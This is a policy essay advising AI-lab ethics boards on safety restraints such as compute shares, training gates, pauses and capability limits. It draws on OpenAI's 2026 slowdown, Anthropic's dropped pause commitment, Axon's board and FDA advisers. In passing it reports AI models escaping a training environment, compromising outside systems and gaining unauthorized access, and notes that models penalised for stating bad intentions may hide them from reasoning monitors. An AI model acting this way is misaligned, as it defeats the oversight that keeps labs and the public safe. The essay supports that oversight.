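| Minimum safety share | The start of each quarter | Gives safety research at least the agreed share of compute | None during the quarter; the board reviews the share yearly | Head of research |
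| Gate before a large training run | A planned run above a set amount of compute | Delays the run | Safeguards pass tests by outside assessors | Chief executive |
| Hold on one line of research | Monitors can't follow a design's reasoning | Keeps experiments below a set size | Monitors catch as much misbehavior as in current models | Head of research |
| Temporary pause | A listed incident or test result | Stops the affected work at once | Staff have found the cause and tested a fix | Head of security, then the chief executive |
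| Limit on capability growth | A model reaches an agreed score | Trains nothing more capable | Monitoring reaches an agreed standard | Directors, ideally together with other labs |
| Withholding a publication | A result would help others build more capable models | Keeps the details back | Others have published the result, or a review date arrives | Head of research, with an outside reader |

A minimum share of compute for safety research is the mildest of the six, because the lab can still train anything with the rest. Managers can evade it by renaming projects or handing over slow chips, but a good ledger should reveal both. They can also let capability research take the safety teams' unused compute each week. A team with a new, larger budget will leave a lot unused while it sets up experiments. If unused compute goes to customers instead, research managers gain nothing by making the safety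 teams wait.

OpenAI accepted the principle behind a gate in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. But a lab under pressure can always produce a document, so the condition should be a test that the lab could fail. A lab could also split one big run into several that each fall below the threshold, so the advice should add up all the runs that build on the same model. It should also count every stage of training. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that most governments' plans for regulating advanced AI assumed that progress would come from more pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

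A hold applies to a kind of research rather than a single run. The best candidate at present is research on designs whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that monitoring AI reasoning is already becoming less effective, and a less readable design would weaken it further. Researchers should still be free to study such designs on a small scale, or they will never learn to monitor them.

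People can break a hold like this without meaning to. Labs try not to reward or punish a model for what it writes in its reasoning, because a model that loses points for stating bad intentions may stop stating them. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic repeatedly trained models this way by accident. Redwood believes that Anthropic takes more care over the central parts of its safety plan, and that the harm is small while the models aren't very dangerous. OpenAI seems to have avoided the mistake, apparently because several of its staff keep checking for it. The advice should therefore name somebody to inspect the training setup before each run. Models can also become harder to read gradually, without anyone choosing a new design, so a drop in the monitors' test results is a better trigger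 for the hold than the use of a particular technique.

The weak point of a rule for temporary pauses is its definition of an incident. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If that is true, a lab with a rule to pause after "serious" incidents could have paused once or 80 times, depending on how it interpreted "serious", so the advice should list the events that would trigger a pause.

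Withholding a publication slows other labs without slowing the lab's own research, but it is easy to abuse. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is legitimate, but the redactions also kept the public from checking much of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR partly addressed this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An ethics board can reasonably ask a lab to withhold a training method, but should rarely ask it to withhold a measurement of how capable or dangerous a model is. Outside assessors should see everything.

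### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI used several of these restraints at once in the summer of 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

Two events prompted the slowdown. In July, OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face and other services during testing. In early August, internal tests of an unreleased model called Astra, which had played no part in the July incident, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. On August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and it announced this the next day.

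OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the critical level. It can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The framework's rules for the critical level apply even to a model the company never plans to release.

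OpenAI acted 25 days before its *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1. A rule that required proof would not have taken effect until the rating was confirmed. An ethics board that writes a trigger should copy the phrase "cannot rule out".

OpenAI described most of the measures in its statement of August 18:

| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters with the ability to execute code or reach the internet | Stopped right after the July incident | Gradually, as staff cleared each workload |
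| Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Stopped around August 7 | Some by August 18, while much of it was still waiting |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks | By August 18 |
| The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Put on hold | OpenAI gave no date |
| Smaller training runs and evaluations | Continued | – |

Other research and the company's products also continued. In its newsletter, OpenAI stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

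During the two weeks, staff strengthened the research environments, tried to break into them and extended the monitoring to more of the work. Safety and alignment projects had priority in moving to the new, more secure environments, which gave them a head start over capability research. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

It is hard to say how much of this the framework caused. The company stopped some of the work on Astra within about a day of deciding that the model might be Critical, which is good evidence that the written threshold mattered. The framework explains the two-week stop less well, since that covered the latest models meant for release in general. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company also faced outside pressure. TechSpot noted that just over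 a week earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that didn't slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that OpenAI, which had already lost several senior safety staff, would have lost more researchers without a pause.

No public evidence shows that an oversight body asked for any of the slowdown. OpenAI's two August statements attribute the finding about Astra to internal evaluations and "expert assessments", and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. Both bodies may well have done their jobs in private, but the published record is not enough to count the slowdown as a success for oversight.

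Even an ethics board that can meet at two days' notice would have struggled to contribute that week, because OpenAI reached its conclusion one evening and announced it the next day. The board's chance to influence the outcome came years earlier, when the company was deciding how to define the Critical level and what should follow from it.

OpenAI said that before going ahead with its largest run, it would use smaller runs to study the model's behavior, check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment". It did not say how much evidence would be enough, and eWeek reported that it had not said when the run would resume. By late November OpenAI had published pretraining scores for GPT-6.2 and for a stronger internal model, so development had clearly continued. Those scores don't show whether the largest run ever started, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. If it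 did, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI had met its own condition.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, this time because an AI agent had escaped from a training environment. The August safeguards had not been enough, although the company deserves credit for being willing to stop twice in two months. After the first pause, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, had argued that labs should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards and that a fixed delay misses the point. The second pause supports her argument, since a lab can wait two weeks without fixing anything.

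### Anthropic's decision not to pause

On August 14, four days before OpenAI described its slowdown, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if people followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios called this a "script flip" because Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic replied that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access during testing.

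Both companies could have been right, since they were judging different models with different safeguards. But Anthropic's conclusion depended on people following the safeguards, and Redwood Research's account of the repeated training errors suggests that this can't be assumed. An ethics board at Anthropic could have accepted the report's reasoning and still asked for an outside test of whether staff were doing what it described.

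Six months earlier, the company would have had a stricter rule to apply. Anthropic had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed that commitment in February 2026 when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for developing more dangerous models. The policy's reason, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, was that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others kept training and deploying models without strong protections, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

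This familiar argument about a less careful rival has some force. If a lab would drop its promise as soon as a competitor pulled ahead, the promise protects nobody, and it is more honest for the lab to admit that in advance. Anthropic has also not given up on pauses in general. In June 2026 it called for a global pause in AI development, and in November it delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks.

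Anthropic removed its pause commitment because a long pause could help a less careful rival, but that reason is too weak to justify removing it. The danger is a reason to limit the commitment, perhaps to pauses of eight weeks at a time, with a recorded vote of the directors to end one early. When a lab drops a commitment before it has ever had to honor it, other labs learn that theirs are negotiable too. Anthropic's leaders chose the delay in November, and nobody could have held them to it if they had chosen differently. An adviser who could have quoted the company's own promise back to it in January could no longer do so by March.

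OpenAI's framework has a milder exception that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause drew criticism when Fortune (2025) covered the update. If several labs have such a clause, one careless release could lower standards at all of them. An ethics board that can't get the clause removed could ask that someone outside the company confirm the rival's release, that the lab publish any change before relying on it, and that the exception never apply at the Critical level.

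### Limits on how capable a model may become

Rules about rivals would matter less if the labs coordinated. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and passing each one "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, as Pachocki had eight days earlier.

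Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower scores are better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, the loss for that token is −log(p), and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of that average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

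OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. That loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7), according to The Rupture Brief. Models began solving open math problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki puts the next window of capability at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks the pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

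A limit on loss has two advantages. The lab knows the loss before reinforcement learning starts, which is a natural point to stop. The limit also accounts for improvements in efficiency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR's staff who prefers a limit on loss to one on compute for that reason, since labs keep learning to get more out of the same chips. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, conceded that the published scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety standards outweighed this.

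Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but doubts that it works as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But they score 127 and 142.5, respectively, on a capability index that Anthropic uses, The Rupture Brief reports. Kaplan warns that if labs capped only pretraining, they would put more into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

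OpenAI's history supports the objection. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores even though they came almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI made in that time, including its reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best models overall, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading labs, a level of capability 12 months away would take about 23 months to reach under a cap, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov thinks a cap could at most halve the pace, and is unsure whether the result applies to the leading labs. Under a real cap, those labs would put all their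 effort into the methods it left unrestricted. Still, a restriction that added even four months would slow progress more than OpenAI's two-week pause.

Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan summarizes it, is for labs to adopt common limits based on loss "and other measurements", not on loss alone. The plan's vagueness is a bigger problem. Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Constantin notes that they do not say where it should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh for a first proposal, but the proposal would not require any lab to change its plans. Choosing a loss limit would also be difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the labs, observed that nobody predicted which abilities would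 appear at which loss.

Each lab measures loss on its own code, so different labs' scores aren't comparable. This is a serious obstacle to an agreement between companies, but it matters much less to an ethics board that advises one lab and only needs to compare that lab's next model with its last. The board could recommend that the lab stop when a model reaches either a set loss on a fixed set of held-out code or a set score on a broad range of capability tests after reinforcement learning, whichever comes first. Outside assessors should keep the test material, since the lab could otherwise train on it or swap in harder code. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan also favors evaluators inside the labs and independent testers. Neither of OpenAI's essays mentions outside checks.

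### A one-page recommendation

Larkfield AI is an invented lab with the ledger of 1,000 units of quarterly research compute, of which 90 go to safety. It plans to start training its next model, L5, on March 1. Its ethics board could send the following advice:

> This memo is for the Head of Research, with a copy to the directors' risk committee. We adopted it on December 10 by seven votes to two, and the dissent is attached. Please reply by December 18, before management adopts the budget. Safety research used 90 of 1,000 units last quarter, or 9 percent by the middle count. You have listed 12 safeguards that L5 will need. Five will be ready by March 1, and the last is due on May 15. We recommend giving safety research at least 150 of next quarter's 1,000 units, counted in the same way, and taking the extra 60 from scaling. Units that safety staff cannot use should go to customers. Neither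 L5 nor any group of runs on the same model that together use more than 50 units should start until outside assessors confirm that all 12 safeguards work and the monitor catches at least 95 of 100 violations that the assessors plant in tests of the current model. The chief executive decides whether to start after reading the assessors' report. No design should use more than 5 units if the monitor catches fewer violations in it than in the current model. You decide when to lift this second restriction, after the assessors have repeated the test. A competitor's release does not lift either restriction, but if you think it changes the case, you can ask us and we will answer within five working days. L5 will start about 11 weeks late, and capability research will run about 4 percent slower next quarter. We will review both restrictions on June 1, and they stay in force until the lab meets the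 conditions.

The 4 percent estimate comes from Gan's assumption that pace follows the square root of compute. Compute for scaling drops from 800 units to 740, and √(740/800) is about 0.96. The board should mention this slowdown first, because the head of research will raise it in the reply.

A monitor that misses too many violations can pass by luck if the test includes only a few. A monitor that catches 85 percent of violations would pass a test with 20 planted violations and a pass mark of 19 about 18 percent of the time. With 100 violations and a pass mark of 95, it would pass less than 0.2 percent of the time. The assessors should write new violations for every attempt, or staff could tune the monitor to catch the old ones.

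The lab could still get around parts of this. It could define the 12 safeguards so loosely that all of them "work" by February, which is why the assessors have to confirm them. It could also improve L5's predecessor in many small steps that never add up to 50 units on one model. If the board suspects this, it should add a limit on capability scores at the June review.

A board that wanted to avoid an argument might send this instead:

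> The Ethics Board welcomes Larkfield's strong commitment to safety. We encourage the company to keep increasing its investment in safety research, make sure safeguards advance as fast as capabilities, and consider delaying major training runs.

The head of research could accept all of this advice the same afternoon, because it would require very little. One extra unit of compute would count as an increase. Having five of the 12 safeguards might count as keeping pace, since the other seven are on the way. The leaders could spend ten minutes on February 28 considering a delay, decide that it wasn't appropriate, and start L5 on schedule the next morning.

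## Getting the advice answered, and what to do when it is refused

Larkfield's head of research has eight days to answer the ethics board's memo. It is easier to thank the board, promise to consider the advice and start L5 on March 1 as planned than to refuse outright. The board should therefore decide in advance what it will do if the answer is no, or if no answer comes. Each time it escalates, it loses more of the goodwill it relies on for information.

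| Step | What it costs the board | When it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a written reply, with reasons, by a set date | A little irritation | Always |
| Recording dissent | The company can quote the minority | Whenever the vote was split or the company declines |
| Checking what the company did | Some trust, because a check implies doubt | Whenever the company has promised compute or a delay |
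| Going to the directors | Frankness from the head of research | When the decision is hard to undo, or after a second refusal |
| Publishing the advice | Much of its access, and perhaps its contract | When the directors have also refused and outsiders bear the risk |
| Resigning | All of its access | When the company bypasses the board or uses its name as cover |

### What counts as an answer

The reply should give a name and a date for everything the head of research accepts. "Accepted in principle" should count as declined until it comes with a date. If no reply arrives by December 18, the board should treat that as a refusal and write to the directors' risk committee the next day. Otherwise the easiest way to refuse is not to reply, since a reply on March 2 would come a day after L5 starts.

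The most useful reasons are ones the board can check. Suppose the head of research won't give safety research 150 units because the safety teams can use only 115 until new staff arrive. The board can look at the usage records and, if this is true, lower its request to 115 and press harder for the delay to L5. It can't check "we need to stay competitive", so it should ask which competitor worries the lab and what an 11-week delay would change. Sometimes the answer will be convincing, and the board should then change its mind. If it never does, the head of research will soon stop giving it reasons.

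When the answer is still no, the board should record its disagreement and a prediction, for example that outside assessors will find a serious failure in L5 by June if it starts with only five of its 12 safeguards. By June everyone can see whether the prediction was right, and if it was wrong, the board should admit it.

The board should also record the reasons of members who voted against the advice, even though the company may cite their dissent to defend refusing it. When Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, defended a plan for drones armed with Tasers, he pointed out that the former police chiefs on the company's ethics board had supported the idea, according to Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022). The board should still record dissent, because a company that learns of a hidden split will trust the next unanimous vote less.

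Someone also needs to check that accepted advice is carried out, as OpenAI's unmet pledge of compute showed. Halfway through the quarter, Larkfield's safety teams should have used about 75 of their 150 units. If they have used only 50, they would have to use the remaining units twice as fast. The board still has time at that point to find out whether the cause is slow hiring or late chips.

### Taking a refusal to the directors

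Larkfield's risk committee already has a copy of the memo, so going to the directors means asking them for a decision. The board should send them a single page with the advice, the reply and a yes-or-no question: should L5 start on March 1 with seven safeguards missing? Asking in early January would give the directors about eight weeks to decide. The board should tell the head of research first and suggest that he or she attend the meeting, so that the request feels less like an ambush.

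A large training run justifies this, but 60 units of compute in one quarter usually don't, because the board can ask again three months later.

Directors may also find that they can't use the powers they have. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Stokel-Walker recounts that employees revolted, investors pressed for Altman's return, and most of the directors who had voted him out left when he came back. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the removal, so the episode was not necessarily a defeat for safety. People still dispute exactly what happened.

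The episode therefore suggests that directors' legal power depends on staff who can threaten to leave, but it is poor evidence of what happens when directors act on safety advice. The directors gave the staff very little explanation, and a specific, documented one might have helped. With an ethics board's file of dated advice, replies and checks, directors would have something to show them. It also helps to ask directors for something small, such as an 11-week delay, because researchers can disagree with it without having to choose between the directors and the chief executive.

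### Axon's ethics board

Axon's ethics board had some success before 2022. After a year of work, it concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for police body cameras, and Axon agreed not to add it, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*. Members also said their advice led Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned a Taser that police could mount on a drone. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written by former board members, describes how the board spent more than a year on the idea. The board narrowed the question to a pilot in which police would use the drone only where approaching an armed person would endanger an officer, who might otherwise fire a gun. It then wrote the safeguards it would want, such as a lock that kept the weapon from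 firing until a supervisor approved.

The board voted eight to four against the pilot, even with every safeguard in place. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The majority doubted that police agencies would follow the rules, and worried about what would happen once the drones spread beyond a few well-run departments.

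The board thought Axon might go ahead anyway, so it also told the company what controls a responsible pilot would need. An ethics board at an AI lab should do the same. Larkfield's board could add that if L5 does start on March 1, outside assessors should test it every week and the lab should stop the run if the monitor's score falls.

Axon didn't run the pilot. Before the board had explained its vote to the company, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a use the board had never evaluated. Protocol reported that board members had about 48 hours' notice, and that Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, repeatedly urged the company to wait. Axon's press release mentioned the board's opposition about 1,200 words in.

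Nine of the twelve members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. But they could not accept that the company had rushed ahead and ignored its commitment to consult them. Smith thought it "unfortunate" that they had left before the company could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

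Axon had promised in its operating principles, published by the Policing Project, to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them. The principles did not require Axon to answer the board in writing or to wait for its advice before making an announcement. Smith stressed that the drone was still only an idea, so he could argue that he had launched nothing. A stricter rule would have closed that gap, but a company that breaks a promise to consult may also break a promise to reply. The rule needs a consequence the company can't cancel, and the most practical one is a right for the board to publish.

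The members who resigned published their reasoning in January 2023. They had signed nondisclosure agreements, so they could discuss only what Axon had already made public. Smith had publicly announced the drones, but AI labs don't announce that they have cut a safety team's compute, so their advisers could resign and be unable to say why. The mandate should therefore let the ethics board publish its recommendation, the vote and the company's answer 30 days after the directors refuse. A rival would learn almost nothing from "We advised delaying the next large training run until outsiders had tested its safeguards, and the company declined."

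Axon paused the drone project within days of the resignations, after the vote and two days of pleading had failed to stop it. Public criticism was also heavy, so the resignations don't deserve all the credit. Axon still didn't abandon the plan. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that the company wrote the following April that it still saw opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads", and that in July it bought a drone maker, Sky-Hero. In September, Axon told The Markup that it was still exploring the concept and had no product for sale.

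Axon also replaced the board with an advisory council led by one of its own executive vice presidents. The old board's reports disappeared from Axon's website, which had no public reports from the new council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, AP reported. Smith says the technology has become much more accurate, and Friedman wants Axon to publish the evidence.

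Axon's promise on face recognition had lasted six years, a decent result for nonbinding advice. By resigning, the nine members won a pause but gave up any say in what came next. They were probably still right to leave, since staying would have made it look as if they had reviewed the school drones. Losing an argument about L5 would not be a good enough reason for Larkfield's board to resign. But if the lab secretly started L5 during the board's review, that would be close to what Axon did.

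### When employees are afraid to talk

An ethics board often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments unless employees are willing to speak. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows how easily employees can become afraid to speak.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

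The researchers give a different account. Korbak's job included serving as METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang says that the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, and the IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

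On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied leaking a story about less monitorable models to the press. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

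Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni dealt closely with outsiders or that Wang opened the email, but public evidence doesn't settle whether any of this broke a rule, or whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. If OpenAI was writing the rules as the work went on, an employee could have broken one in good faith. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four groups it invited inside in November.

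The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI was fully justified, because the company hasn't explained what conduct it was punishing. Suppose ten researchers know that their lab has relabeled capability projects as safety work, and each has a 20 percent chance of telling the ethics board, independently of the others. The board then has an 89 percent chance of hearing about it. If fear cuts each person's chance to 2 percent, the board's chance falls to 18 percent. When only two people know, it falls from 36 percent to 4. Fear therefore cuts the board's chance by a larger factor when fewer people know, and the secrets known to the fewest people may well be the most serious.

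The board should ask the company for a written rule that answering the board's questions never breaches confidentiality. It could also ask the company to explain its reasons, in confidence, before dismissing anyone who has spoken to the board in the past six months. Axon's board chose one member each year as an ombudsperson, to whom the company's AI staff could bring concerns. Schuett and colleagues think this kind of role is promising but warn that it could easily make things worse. If the board repeats a detail that only two people knew, their manager can guess who talked. It is safer to ask the company for a record that would show the same fact.

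### The charge of ethics washing

Critics of company ethics boards would say the whole procedure is for show. *Ethics washing* means using ethics to improve a company's reputation without letting it constrain the company. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, summarizes research in which principles and values pages are treated as communications, while product plans and release schedules determine the real decisions. On this view, an ethics board makes things worse because the public and lawmakers may think somebody is already watching the company. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop."

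The best reply is that advice on record makes it riskier for a company to do the wrong thing. If Larkfield starts L5 against dated written advice and the model causes harm, no executive can claim that nobody warned them. Courts, journalists and investors could all use the record. After the resignations at Axon, a foundation submitted a shareholder proposal to end the drone project, citing Axon's failure to consult its ethics board.

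Smith also said in his defense that Axon wanted skeptics of the police on its ethics board, and would have had to balance them with more supporters of the police if the board had power over the company. That is a good argument for an advisory board, but only at a company that listens to its board.

Two interview studies of ethics staff inside technology companies help test both the charge and the reply. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, including 21 current or former ethics workers. The ethics workers' colleagues were mostly friendly, but ethical problems tended to go unaddressed when fixing them would have delayed a launch. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would back the team if it got in the way of somebody's product. This fits the charge fairly well. But Ali and colleagues consider the usual ethics-washing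 story too simple, because some ethics staff did change products by finding allies or by presenting a problem as one of product quality. Their success depended largely on who happened to be on the product team.

Companies also reorganize their teams so often that these alliances don't last. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. This favors written advice, which a new head of research can still read after everyone involved has moved on.

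*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics in the United States. The interviewees had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Three months before a major launch, one was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had clear ethics guidelines and a formal release process, so good procedures are not enough to make a company act on what its staff find.

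Several people also told Ahlawat and colleagues that their companies had known about problems with generative AI that later made the news, but hadn't made fixing them a priority. This counts against the reply, because knowing about a problem evidently wasn't enough to make these companies prioritize it. Companies did respond to legal risk. One person said that a single lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override executives, however much they disagreed. Ethics staff also got unusual control over products during a public crisis.

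A written warning is therefore most effective when it can reach someone with the power to penalize the company for ignoring it, such as a regulator or a court. For the same reason, the company's lawyers may prefer that executives never answer the ethics board in writing. If the head of research will reply only in meetings, the board should send minutes the same day and say that it will treat them as the company's answer unless somebody corrects them.

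Neither study looked at outside advisers on a research agenda, and the people who agreed to talk may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements. But *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found similarly mixed results, with both real progress and persistent problems.

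The charge of ethics washing is largely justified when a board's advice stays secret and the company doesn't have to answer it. It is weaker when the company must respond with written reasons and the board can publish a refusal. If the company still won't agree to either condition after a year, the members should probably resign, because by then the company is benefiting more from their names than anyone is from their advice.

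## Judging whether advice changes what gets researched

Suppose Larkfield starts L5 in the middle of May, 11 weeks late, with all 12 safeguards working. The ethics board recommended this, but the lab may have delayed for other reasons, such as the late arrival of its new chips or its lawyers' concerns about California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Anthropic delayed its latest model in November 2026 without any publicly known request from an ethics board. If a board had recommended that delay in October, it could have presented the decision as its main achievement in its annual report, even though Anthropic might have delayed the model anyway.

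Agreement between a board's advice and the lab's decisions shows little by itself about whether the advice changed anything. A board that gets the lab to do three of ten things it didn't want to do has changed more than a board whose ten recommendations all happen because the lab already planned them.

### Comparing the lab with its plan and its rivals

To estimate the influence of its advice, a board needs to know what the lab planned beforehand, what the lab did afterward, and what similar labs did in the same months without such advice.

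Suppose Larkfield allocated 100 of 1,000 units to safety research in its draft budget and 150, the amount the board requested, in its final budget, an increase of 5 percentage points. In the three weeks between the two budgets, an AI agent escaped at another company, and three rivals without ethics boards raised their safety shares by an average of 2 points. Larkfield would probably have done something similar without the advice, which leaves about 3 points, or 30 units, attributable to the board. If the rivals had been planning their increases since the summer, subtracting the full 2 points is too strict, so the board's contribution is somewhere between 30 and 50 units.

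A lab can distort this comparison by putting 80 units in the draft so that it has something to concede. The board should therefore also look at the plan from a quarter earlier, before anyone knew what the board would ask for. A head of research who expects criticism may instead put 130 units in the draft, and the comparison will then miss the influence the board had before it wrote its advice.

Rivals are an imperfect comparison because there are few of them and they watch each other. If one copies Larkfield's delay, subtracting the rival's delay from Larkfield's understates the board's effect. The board's influence is easier to identify when its advice is very specific. A lab might decide on its own to test its monitor, but if it plants 100 violations and sets the pass mark at 95, as the board's memo advised, it probably got the idea from the memo.

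AI companies don't publish their draft research budgets, so outsiders can't yet make this comparison. Other fields have kept better records of what happened to expert advice.

### Drug regulators and their advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a drug, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, compared the votes at 376 meetings from 2008 through 2015 with the agency's later decisions. Of these meetings, 271 concerned the first approval of a product, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*. The FDA departed from the advice in 22 percent of cases, or about 83. In three quarters of those it was stricter than its advisers, for example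 by turning down a product they favored. It departed more often when the committee was divided and when the question concerned a product's safety rather than a new approval. Media coverage had no measurable effect on whether the FDA followed the advice.

The 78 percent rate of following the advice may overstate the advisers' influence. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found 88 percent agreement for drugs from 2010 to 2021, but they point out that the advisers may simply predict what the FDA was going to do anyway. The agency may also set up a committee in a way that favors the decision it wants.

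Their figures for new drugs allow a rough check. A year after the vote, the FDA's decision matched the committee's in 86 percent of cases. If votes and decisions had been unrelated, they would still have matched about 55 percent of the time, because both were usually favorable. The 31-point difference is too large to be chance, but influence doesn't explain all of it, because the committee and the agency's own staff study the same clinical trials.

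The length of the follow-up can even reverse the result. One year after the votes, the FDA had not approved 22 of the 149 new drugs that committees favored and had approved 8 of the 66 they opposed, so it looked stricter than its advisers. By November 2022, leaving out votes that a later vote replaced, only 5 of the favored drugs still lacked approval and the FDA had approved 20 of the opposed ones, so it looked more lenient. Many of the approvals of opposed drugs came years after the vote, when new evidence may have appeared, so they weren't always a rejection of the advice.

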